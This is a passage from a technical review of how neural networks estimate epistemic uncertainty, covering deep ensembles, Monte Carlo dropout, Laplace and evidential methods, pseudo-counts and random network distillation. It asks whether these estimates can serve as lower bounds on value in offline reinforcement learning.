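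They evaluate such networks by their joint predictions, which are predictions of several outcomes together. Unlike a prediction of a single outcome, a joint prediction can separate randomness from missing knowledge. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 50%. The coin may be fair, or it may always land on the same side and nobody knows which. For two flips, the right joint prediction is 25% for each of the four results if the coin is fair, and 50% for two heads and 50% for two tails if it always lands on the same side.

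On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. The paper also proves that good joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions, while good predictions of single outcomes may lead to decisions no better than guessing. This is a good reason to compare methods by their joint predictions, but the score is again an average and doesn't provide a bound.

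### The wide-network limit

In the wide-network limit, where networks are treated as infinitely wide, theory completely describes a deep ensemble using two functions. K(x,x′) is the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at x and x′ over the random initial weights. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x,x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In this limit, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training.

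He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this to write down what a network computes after training to convergence on the squared error. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and f₀ the untrained network, and write c(x) for the row of numbers Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹. Then

f(x) = f₀(x) + c(x)(Y − f₀(X))

The network starts from its random output at x and corrects it by a weighted sum of its initial errors on the training data. Since untrained outputs average zero, the mean of a very large ensemble is c(x)Y. Members differ only in f₀(x) − c(x)f₀(X), and the variance of this is

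Var f(x) = K(x,x) − 2c(x)K(X,x) + c(x)K(X,X)c(x)ᵀ

This formula contains the training inputs but not the labels. It measures how badly the network's interpolation would predict a random untrained network's output at x from that untrained network's outputs on the training inputs. Replacing every reward in the dataset with a random number would leave the variance unchanged. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 would also leave it unchanged, even though all the estimates would become 1,000 times as large. The disagreement therefore cannot reflect how noisy or wrong the targets are.

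An uncertainty estimate can account for noise without using the observed labels. The count-based bound from Hoeffding's inequality does not use the observed rewards, but it allows for as much noise as their range permits. The ensemble's formula has no term for noise, so its disagreement about the coin vanished after one flip.

In networks of practical width, unlike in the infinite-width limit, training changes the features and therefore the kernel, so the labels can affect how much the ensemble members disagree. There is no particular reason for this effect to match the noise in the labels.

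The formula is not a posterior variance either. It would be one if K and Θ were multiples of each other, but they are not when training changes all the layers. He and colleagues correct this by adding to each member a fixed random function that supplies the missing covariance, Θ − K. In the limit, the modified ensemble is never more confident than a standard one. They trained it to predict US flight delays using the first 700,000 flights of 2008. It did slightly worse than a standard ensemble on the flights that came next, but better on flights from later in the year, when conditions had changed. It was also much better at avoiding confident errors when a classifier of handwritten digits was given letters, but a test with colour photographs showed no clear difference.

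Even the repaired formula does not depend on the labels. It can account for noise, but only through a variance that the user supplies, as in the linear case. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirm that the standard ensemble has no posterior interpretation as it stands, and show that a novelty score that takes less computation has the same variance in the limit.

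### Disagreement away from the data

A linear model with two weights shows why ensemble members disagree outside the training data. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training input be (1,0), with label y. Training moves w₁ until it equals y but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the prediction at (1,0). At the query (1,1), each member therefore predicts y plus its own initial w₂. If the initial weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble variance at the query is α², whatever y is.

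Suppose y = 3 and the true w₂ is −5, so the correct answer at the query is −2. With α = 0.1, a large ensemble predicts 3 with a disagreement of 0.1, and subtracting 1.64 standard deviations gives a "95% lower bound" of 2.84. The prediction is off by 5, or 50 standard deviations. With α = 10 and the same data, the bound is −13.4, which is valid, so whether the bound holds here depends on the choice of initial weights.

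Young proves the general result for linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. The ensemble variance at a query x is α²‖P_N x‖², where P_N x is the component of x orthogonal to all the training inputs. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with variance τ², the correct posterior variance is τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct variance, and this factor can be arbitrarily large or small.

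Young checked the formula with 20 training examples in 60 dimensions, using an ensemble of 256 members and eleven values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The ensemble variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, but equalled the true posterior variance only where α equalled τ.

The ensemble does sample a Bayesian posterior here, but only for a prior with variance α², and people normally choose the initial scale to make training work well, not to describe their environment. Because the factor ‖P_N x‖² appears in both formulas, the ensemble still ranks queries in the correct order of uncertainty, even when every estimate is wrong. This ranking is specific to the simple prior in the theorem, but it suggests how disagreement can be useful without being calibrated.

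Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a different model in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. Their networks have fixed random features, and training fits only the last layer, starting from zero. When there are more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many such networks equals a single infinitely wide network. The ensemble's disagreement is then the expected squared difference between the predictions of a finite-width network and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much extra width would change the predictions, and it vanishes as the networks widen, even without more data. Dern and colleagues conclude that this disagreement generally has neither a frequentist nor a Bayesian interpretation. In their experiments, ensembles of networks with all layers trained also behaved much like single large networks,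 though the match was less exact.

Disagreement can also vanish because training succeeds. Young's other theorem concerns networks trained on a long series of tasks instead of one dataset, which is how predictors that learn from examples in their input are trained. The experiment uses the noisy version of the coin-flip example, with a new hidden flip in each task. The network has to predict the label at 1 from twelve random bits that contain no information about the flip. The best available prediction is 50%, so the networks all learn to agree on 50%, although the true probability in any given task is either 10% or 90%.

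Young trained ensembles of eight small networks in this way and repeated the experiment ten times. The networks' disagreement, measured on the information scale used for epistemic uncertainty, fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368 nats. The theorem shows that the same happens with any number of networks if training converges to the unique best predictor.

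A lower bound from these ensembles would be about 0.5, which would be too high in half of the tasks. Ordinary calibration tests would not detect this, because labels predicted with 50% probability occur half the time. But the theorem doesn't describe a deep ensemble trained once on an offline dataset. Such a dataset doesn't determine a unique answer outside its support, and the linear result describes this case more closely.

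### Bias and the draw of the data

Networks in an ensemble can also make the same error where there is data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They divide a network's error into bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over all possible datasets and random starts. Variance comes from the random draw of the dataset and the randomness of training. The members of a deep ensemble share one dataset, so their disagreement reflects only the variance from training.

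One test of this used an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. Knowing the curve made it possible to draw 20 fresh datasets and train ten networks on each. The networks in an ordinary ensemble of ten disagreed less than these 200 did.

On the left, the ensemble's members all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so their predictions were similar but wrong, and their variance outputs counted the error as noise. Bootstrap ensembles still fell short of the reference, as did the other methods Jiménez and colleagues tried. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty and assessing bias separately. A value bound needs an upper bound on the error instead.

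The same division shows a problem with how people use ensembles. They usually report the average of the members' predictions, and averaging M members divides the variance from the randomness of training by M. Most of the error in a large ensemble's average therefore comes from the bias and the draw of the data, which the disagreement among members does not measure.

### The frequentist defence

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept that ensembles capture only the randomness of training, but argue that this randomness accounts for most of the uncertainty. Their bootstrap estimator gives the training examples random weights and varies the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the data. They prove that the ratio of this estimator to the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty tends to 1 as the dataset grows. They then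 split the estimator into a part due to reweighting the examples and a part due to the seed, and compare both with the disagreement among members of a deep ensemble on four classification tasks.

| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble disagreement ÷ seed part | Ensemble's approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
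| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

The two ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs, and the last column is calculated from them. The value in that column is smallest for the skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. The ensembles ranked inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

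These measurements help explain why ensembles do well at tasks that depend only on ranking, such as picking out unfamiliar inputs. However, the theorem does not cover the part of the uncertainty that ensembles capture, because its proof assumes that enough data determine a single best set of weights. Under that assumption, every seed would lead to the same network, so the seed part would be zero and a deep ensemble would show no disagreement. In the experiments, the seed part is the larger of the two parts.

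Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions are doubtful for deep networks and that their result may have little bearing on small datasets. They also suggest that people who want less uncertainty may do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. This is sensible advice for reducing the randomness of training, but adding more networks would never show that the coin is fair. Some ensemble methods have proven bounds, under further assumptions.

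Both papers find that a deep ensemble omits the uncertainty from the draw of the data, but they differ mainly on how much this matters. Jain and Bates have the better evidence for ranking inputs. For a bound, an omission of 22% to 46% is serious, and neither their estimator nor the ensemble includes bias.

### When the members hardly differ

This approach assumes that different seeds produce noticeably different networks. If the members converge to similar solutions, their uncertainty estimates are narrow even when their shared prediction is wrong, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that stand in for engineering simulations.

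Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this in message-passing graph networks, which make a prediction for each point in a graph, such as a junction on a road map, partly from its neighbours. They tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets. In computer vision, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network does. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression. The regression gain came mostly from slightly better predictions, not better uncertainty estimates. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

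The worst result was on a road network, where the task was to fill in traffic speeds between sensors. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39. Predicting the same normal distribution everywhere scored 1.37, and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method designed for smooth functions, scored 0.98. The individual graph networks were overconfident, and their predictions differed too little for the ensemble to correct this.

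Vieira and colleagues give a proof that helps explain the collapse. Message passing tends to make predictions at neighbouring points similar. The members all fit the training points, so any two of them differ little there, and the difference changes only gradually from point to point. It can become large only at points poorly connected to the training data. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

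The finding applies to one family of networks, and the architecture does not rule out better estimates, since a Bayesian graph network beat the constant prediction on the road data. But the finding shows that ensemble members can agree because of their architecture, not only because of the data. If the architecture favours smooth answers, the members will agree on a smooth answer even when the truth is not smooth.

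*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test closer to reinforcement learning, using five networks that predict how an environment will develop. When the actions came from a policy for the task, which kept the inputs near the training data, disagreement tracked the prediction error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.678. With random actions, which led further from that data, the correlation was 0.027. Adding a score for closeness to the training data improved the overall ranking of errors, but neither measure was a calibrated estimate. A penalty based on disagreement alone may therefore be no larger in the poorly covered regions where a policy search finds its overestimates than it is elsewhere.

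## Estimating uncertainty with dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods

The spread of an ensemble's predictions depends on its members' random initial weights, which are drawn without regard to the environment. A Bayesian neural network makes its starting assumptions explicit as a prior over its weights, which it updates on the data. Each set of weights sampled from the posterior gives one prediction, and the spread of these predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

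Computing the posterior exactly requires integrating over all the weights, which is infeasible when there are millions of them, so practical methods approximate the posterior. Whether the result can serve as a bound depends on how accurate the approximation is and on what the exact posterior would guarantee.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training it switches off hidden units at random, setting their outputs to zero, and normally all the units stay on once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time, which is now called Monte Carlo dropout. For an input x, it works as follows:

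1. Switch off each unit at random, with the same probability as in training, and compute the output.
2. Repeat this T times with fresh random choices.
3. Take the average of the T outputs as the prediction and their variance as the epistemic uncertainty.

Predicting a single noisy outcome also requires adding a noise variance, which Gal and Ghahramani derive from the strength of the weight decay (the penalty on large weights). The method is popular because it works with any network already trained with dropout, without retraining.

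The justification comes from variational inference, which picks the member of a family of simple distributions that lies closest to the posterior. If ω stands for the weights and q for a member of the family, the best q minimises

−E_q[log p(Y | X, ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term measures how badly weights drawn from q fit the data, and the second measures how far q is from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani choose a family in which each draw is a set of fixed weight matrices with some units' weights randomly set to zero, which is the same as a network with those units switched off. Estimating the first term with one random draw per training example gives the usual dropout training loss, and the second term is approximately a weight decay penalty. Ordinary dropout training therefore already finds the best q in this family, up to these approximations.

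The argument does not bound the distance between the best q and the posterior. That distance could be large, because training can adjust only the weights when the dropout rate is fixed.

In one experiment, networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide had to extrapolate. Far from the data, a standard network predicted a senseless value with high confidence. Monte Carlo dropout gave an equally senseless prediction, but with a wide spread. The spread kept growing with distance from the data when the units were rectified linear (zero for negative inputs and linear for positive ones), but stayed bounded with tanh units. The uncertainty estimate therefore depended on the choice of unit, which has nothing to do with carbon dioxide.

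### A spread that does not shrink with data

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that at a fixed dropout rate the spread of the dropout distribution does not shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues later stated a lemma that copying every record in the dataset any number of times leaves the distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average loss and copying does not change the average. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, since real datasets grow by new records, but in a model with a single weight the spread does not shrink with new records either.

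Let the model's output be zw, where w is the weight and z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Every target in the dataset equals y. The expected squared loss is

p(y − w)² + (1 − p)y²

Only the first term depends on w, so training sets w = y. The output is then y with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has a mean of py and a standard deviation of

|y| √(p(1 − p))

Dropout's spread does not depend on the number of data points, N. With y = 1 and p = 0.9, it is 0.3 for both 10 data points and 10 million. With a standard normal prior for the weight and a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(N+1). This is 0.30 for 10 data points, which dropout happens to match, but 0.0003 for 10 million. Adding the weight decay prescribed by Gal and Ghahramani's theory makes the estimate slightly worse, because the decay weakens as N grows, so w and the spread both rise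 towards their values without decay.

Because of this, pessimism fails in the bandit with 1,000 actions. If the network has one weight per action, training sets each weight to that action's average reward. With p = 0.9, subtracting 1.64 standard deviations from the dropout mean gives 0.408 times that average. The lucky bad actions, with one pull each, get a lower bound of 0.408, and the good action, with 10,000 pulls, gets 0.404. The ranking is the same as with plain averages, so a bad action is chosen. Weight decay could correct the ranking, since it shrinks the weights of rarely tried actions the most, but that correction would come from the prior, and the dropout spread would contribute nothing.

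The spread can also be too small. If the one-weight model has a constant term that dropout never switches off, training fits y with the constant and sets the weight to zero. The spread is then zero after a single observation.

Dropout can also assign its uncertainty to the wrong inputs. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and dropout applied to those units, the variance of the output is a sum of terms, one per unit, each proportional to the square of the unit's output. A rectified linear unit's output is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, so its square is convex along any line of inputs, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The variance at an input between two others therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those two. If a hospital has records for doses of 50 mg and 150 mg but none in between, dropout in such a network can't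 give a higher variance at 100 mg than at both of those doses. This proof does not cover deeper networks.

### Learning the dropout rate

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall accept Osband's objection to a fixed dropout rate and respond by learning the rate from the data. At a fixed rate, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and then it no longer fits the data. They treat the rate as part of q and choose it with the same variational objective. This adds a term to the objective that pulls the rate towards one half, and the pull weakens relative to the data as N grows. An on-off choice cannot be differentiated, so during training they replace it with a random number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

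They tested this on points from a straight line with added noise, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the spread of the predictions shrank. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that in linear regression the dropout rate approaches zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

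A bound also needs the spread to shrink at the right speed. For the one-weight model with a standard normal prior and noise variance 1, the objective in that chapter can be minimised by hand. If the average target is ȳ, the best keep probability satisfies

log( p/(1 − p) ) = N²ȳ² / (2(N + 1))

The right-hand side grows in proportion to N, so the dropout rate 1 − p falls exponentially. The table compares the standard deviations for ȳ = 1.

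| Data points | Exact posterior | Dropout, p fixed at 0.9 | Dropout, p learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00000000002 |

Learning the dropout rate makes the spread, which otherwise never shrinks, practically vanish after 100 observations. The rate falls much more slowly in a wide network, as in the straight-line experiment, because the pull towards one half grows with the width of the layer.

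Each layer also uses the same dropout rate for every input, whether the dataset contains one record similar to it or 10,000. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

### Laplace approximations, last layers and long sampling runs

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and replaces the logarithm of the posterior with a quadratic function that has the same curvature at the trained weights. This gives a normal distribution centred on those weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. In the one-weight model the curvature is N + 1, so the variance is 1/(N+1), which is the exact posterior variance and shrinks with data as it should. For a large network, the full table of curvatures is too big to store, so people simplify it. The approximation also describes only the weights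 near one solution, although very different weights may fit the data equally well.

Tests of the Laplace approximation often measure something other than coverage. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) compares it with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five on a classifier of faults in electricity supply. Laplace scored best, but the scores measured how well each method's explanations located the disturbance in the signal.

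A Bayesian last layer restricts the calculation to the final layer. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn an input x into a list of features φ(x), and the output is a weighted sum of these. The posterior for the final weights is then exact, and the variance of the prediction is

φ(x)ᵀ ( I/λ + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/σ² )⁻¹ φ(x)

where λ is the prior variance of each weight, σ² is the noise variance and the sum runs over the training data. The variance falls as similar inputs accumulate, and some methods with proved bounds on value build on this. But the formula treats the features as known. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns of the consequence for a close relative, a Gaussian process placed on learned features. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one, the variance has no reason to increase.

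One can also sample from the true posterior, but this takes a great deal of computation. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates a sequence of random weight settings, each depending on the one before, whose distribution converges to the posterior (*Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021). Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a version that uses the gradient to avoid wandering at random. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to modern networks, using the whole dataset in every step and spreading the work over hundreds of Google's machine-learning chips. At the time, this was the most precise tool for studying such posteriors. However, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of an infinitely long run, and the posterior has many separate peaks in millions of dimensions, so a finite run may miss some of them. The method is therefore more useful for checking methods that need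 less computation than for producing bounds.

### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

An evidential network outputs its uncertainty directly, without approximating a posterior over its weights. To predict a coin flip, an ordinary network outputs a single probability of heads, θ, while an evidential network outputs a distribution Q over possible values of θ. A wide Q is supposed to indicate little evidence. The training loss for Q is the average loss of a θ drawn from Q.

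Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that this does not reward an honest Q. With the squared loss, and y equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails,

E_Q[(θ − y)²] = (mean of Q − y)² + variance of Q

The variance only adds to the loss, so the best Q puts all its weight on one value of θ, the observed share of heads. By Jensen's inequality, no convex loss, including the logarithmic loss, is lower for a spread-out Q than for one concentrated at its mean. After a single flip that lands heads, the loss is lowest for a network that puts all its weight on θ = 1, meaning that the coin always lands heads.

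Choosing a better loss would not solve this problem. A network can learn probabilities from outcomes because some losses have their lowest expected value at the true probability. Bengs and colleagues point out that Q has no such target. The coin has one fixed θ, so there is no true distribution of θ to sample from. They argue that learning a distribution over θ has to be Bayesian and therefore needs a prior.

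One can supply a prior by adding a penalty for Q's distance from it. If the loss is logarithmic and summed over the data, and the penalty has a weight of one, the minimiser is the exact posterior. But if training averages the loss over the data and keeps the penalty's weight at some fixed λ, the minimiser is the posterior that 1/λ flips would give, however many flips there were. Fixed-rate dropout has the same flaw. With λ = 0.1, a uniform prior and equal numbers of heads and tails, Q has a standard deviation of 0.14. This is correct for 10 flips, but Q would be equally wide after 10 million, when the correct figure is 0.00016.

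In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) describes later work that found some of the expected behaviour to be impossible. The paper also describes a general conclusion that evidential networks are unsuitable for quantifying epistemic uncertainty.

### What an exact posterior would guarantee

Even with an exact posterior, a 95% credible bound would be correct 95% of the time only on average over the prior. For a particular environment, the frequency can be anything.

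In the one-weight model with a standard normal prior and noise variance 1, the 95% lower bound is the posterior mean minus 1.645/√(N+1). The probability that this bound lies below the true value varies, as the table shows.

| True value | 1 observation | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| −2 | 63% | 93% | 95% |
| −3 | 25% | 91% | 95% |

The average over the prior is 95% in each column. The failures occur where the truth is much worse than is likely under the prior, the cases a lower bound is supposed to guard against.

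If the prior is correct, the posterior probability that the bound is correct is 95% given any dataset, even for an action chosen after looking at the data. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, it therefore needs no correction like the factor of 1,000 in the bandit. But if the prior is too optimistic about rarely tried actions, a search for the highest bound will again tend to find actions whose bounds are too high.

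With enough data the prior stops mattering, as the last column shows. The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which credible and confidence intervals come to coincide as the amount of data grows, provided that the model is correct, it has a fixed number of parameters that the data can determine, and the prior does not rule out their true values.

Large networks do not meet these conditions. They often have more weights than there are training examples, and people use bigger networks when they have more data. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so no amount of data can identify a single setting. The data also do not determine the predictions outside their support. In the earlier two-weight example, where the data carry no information about the second weight, an exact posterior with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 gives the same invalid bound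 as the ensemble with small initial weights.

A wrong likelihood can make uncertainty estimates unreliable even when data are plentiful. Offline datasets consist of trajectories, and successive records in a trajectory may be nearly identical. Suppose that four records carry only as much information as one, but the likelihood treats them as independent. The posterior's standard deviation is then half of what it should be, and a nominal 95% lower bound holds about 79% of the time. Collecting more data of the same kind does not improve this coverage.

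In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) attribute poor uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs to fixed priors. Their prior depends on both the training inputs and the new ones, and widens where the new inputs are far from the training data. To train the method, they simulate shifts by drawing small random samples from the training set. They report substantially better estimates. But these samples cannot show how the environment behaves where the training set has no records, so the width of the prior there remains an assumption.

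### Coverage measured under distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a network's inputs come from different conditions than its training data. Policy search causes this because a new policy visits states that the dataset rarely contains. The recent measurements of coverage come from engineering, but they are of the same methods.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars. The training data contained only fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, while the test data also included notchbacks and estates. The data come from simulations without noise, so an interval only has to account for the network's own error, which is close to what a value bound requires. The intervals had a nominal coverage of 95%.

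| Method | Fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout with learned rates | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| The same, rescaled | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Ensemble of five | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| The same, rescaled | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| The same, rescaled | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Rescaling multiplies the standard deviations by constants fitted on another 100 fastbacks. For dropout, the constants were between 3.6 and 5.0. The Gaussian process did well without rescaling mainly because it separately learned the typical size of its errors. Its epistemic standard deviation was only about a tenth of the total.

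Rescaling nearly solves the problem for these cars, but the shift was mild. On estates, the dropout network's pressure errors grew by 18% while its spread grew by only 3%, and a constant factor cannot correct for that mismatch. A harder test used wing profiles at angles outside the training range. The typical error there was 2.0 times the rescaled standard deviation for dropout and 4.7 times for the Gaussian process. The ratio should be 1. Dropout's ratio was smaller partly because its predictions were already poor inside the range.

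Hoarau reports a more favourable result, in which Monte Carlo dropout was among the best calibrated methods on simple yes-or-no questions about small photographs. For groups of inputs with similar predictions, the calibration criterion compares the variance of the individual predictions with their average squared distance from the true frequency. That squared distance equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction, so the two quantities agree whenever the mean prediction is right, however large or small the spread. The result suggests that dropout's average predictions were fairly accurate, but it doesn't show that the spread was the right size.

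*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the broadest comparison. They tested 12 methods, including Bayesian and ensemble ones, on seven datasets, using 95% intervals. When the test data were a random part of the same dataset as the training data, the conformal methods, which set the width of their intervals from errors on held-out data, covered at least 94.6% of the outcomes on every dataset. All the intervals are for single outcomes, so they allow for noise, and this allowance may hide errors in the mean.

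They then tested the methods under conditions absent from the training data, such as concrete older than any training specimen, ships at higher speeds or a jet engine with a new type of fault. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval, and a statistical test showed no consistent ranking among them. The remaining method gave no finite interval for 85% of the points.

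Lawal and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the prior. In a Gaussian process, the kernel defines the prior, and choosing it on the training data raised coverage under the severe shift in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to 47 percentage points. Some Gaussian processes reached full coverage, but their intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the target. Improvements from tuning on held-out training data barely predicted improvements under the severe shift, with a correlation of 0.04.

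## Estimating uncertainty with novelty and density scores

In the engineering tests, coverage fell sharply once the inputs differed from the training data. Novelty scores measure this difference directly, rather than how much predictions vary. Most need only one or two networks.

| Score | What it computes for an input |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | How much a density model's probability for the input rises after one more example of it |
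| Random network distillation | The error of a trained network in imitating a fixed random network |
| Likelihood | The probability density of the input under a generative model |
| Feature distance | How far the input lies from the training data, measured in a network's internal features |

Of these scores, only the feature distance can depend on the rewards in the dataset, and only through the features. Turning any of the scores into a bound therefore also requires showing how large the error can be at a given level of unfamiliarity.

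### Counts from a density model

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a substitute for visit counts that also works with camera images. It comes from a density model, which learns how probable each state is. Let ρ be the model's probability for a state after training on the data, and ρ′ its probability after one further example of that state. If the model had simply counted N̂ visits to the state out of n̂ in total, we would have

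ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these equations gives the pseudo-count

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

One more example of a familiar state hardly changes the probability the model assigns to it, so the state's pseudo-count is large. If the model is a table of observed frequencies, the pseudo-count equals the true count.

Bellemare and colleagues used the pseudo-count N̂ in an exploration bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), choosing the 0.05 through a coarse search. Most published agents scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, but their agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

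A lower bound would use N̂ in place of n in the visit-count formula, so that the penalty shrinks as 1/√N̂. But Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of n independent samples, and N̂ need not be the size of any sample. For example, a dataset from the 8×8 grid might contain 500 uses of a given action in the top-left corner, 500 in the bottom-right corner and none elsewhere. For that action, a density model that learns rows and columns separately gives the top-right corner a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One visit would raise this to (501/1001)², or about 0.2505, so the pseudo-count is 375. The two corners with 500 visits also get 375, so the penalty is about 11 in all three corners, on a scale of 0 to 100, although the data contain nothing about the top-right one. A common approximation, given in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019),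 leaves out the factor 1 − ρ′ and raises the pseudo-count to 500.

The 375 comes from the density model's assumption that rows and columns are independent. The value network is a separate network with different training targets, so it may generalise to the top-right corner differently, or badly. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that each density model implies its own measure of distance between states, and leave open where that measure should come from. They also note that their value network learned much more slowly than their density model.

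The pseudo-count also depends on the density model's learning rate. Suppose each new example moves the model's probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that example. Then N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α. If 1% of the first n = 1,000,000 states were x, the true count of x is 10,000. A learning rate of α = 1/n gives about 10,000, but α = n^(−2/3) gives about 100, even though the model's probabilities still converge to the correct ones. This undercount is a safe error because it makes the penalty too large. A learning rate a hundred times smaller than 1/n would give a count of a million and a penalty ten times too small. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the theory requires a learning rate that decays over time, which is not how people usually train networks.

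Bellemare and colleagues saw such distortions in the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road. The chicken was at its starting position about 140,000 times and reached the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts for these two events were in the right order. They were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio was wrong, but an exploring agent can tolerate these errors.

### Imitating a random network

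Random network distillation avoids density models. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it as an exploration bonus. A target network g keeps its random initial weights, and a predictor network u learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the data. The score of an input x is the average squared error over the K outputs:

score(x) = (1/K) Σ (u_i(x) − g_i(x))²

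The predictor matches the target on the training data but is not trained to match it elsewhere. The method was the first to beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Zanger and colleagues worked out what this score measures in the wide-network limit. The formula for a trained ensemble member also applies to the predictor, with the same weights c(x) on the training inputs X and the target's outputs as the labels. The remaining error is then

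u(x) − g(x) = d(x) − c(x)d(X), where d = u₀ − g

and u₀ is the untrained predictor. An ensemble member differs from the ensemble's mean by f₀(x) − c(x)f₀(X), which is the same expression with one random network f₀ in place of d. Since d is the difference between two independent random networks of the same architecture, its variance is twice as large. The expected squared distillation error is therefore exactly twice the ensemble variance. (The paper's corollary omits the 2, but its proof divides by it.)

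A further theorem shows that, in the limit, half the distillation score of a network with K outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of a finite ensemble of K + 1 separately trained networks. The outputs are independent in this limit, even though they share hidden layers. The common distribution is a scaled chi-squared with K degrees of freedom, so small ensembles give noisy estimates. The sample variance of five networks has a standard deviation of 71% of its mean, and it falls below 18% of its mean one time in twenty. With 512 outputs, the standard deviation of the distillation score is only 6% of its mean. An ensemble would need 513 networks to match this.

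Zanger and colleagues also change the target so that the errors follow a Bayesian posterior. As in He and colleagues' ensembles, a random function supplies the missing covariance, Θ(x,x′) − K(x,x′). Here this function is the new target, which is linear in the predictor's own initial gradients and leaves out those of the last layer. Together with the predictor's initial output, which has covariance K, this gives d the covariance Θ. The variance of the error after training is then

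Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹Θ(X,x)

This is the exact posterior variance when the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance Θ. Adding the error of one output to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a random draw from the posterior.

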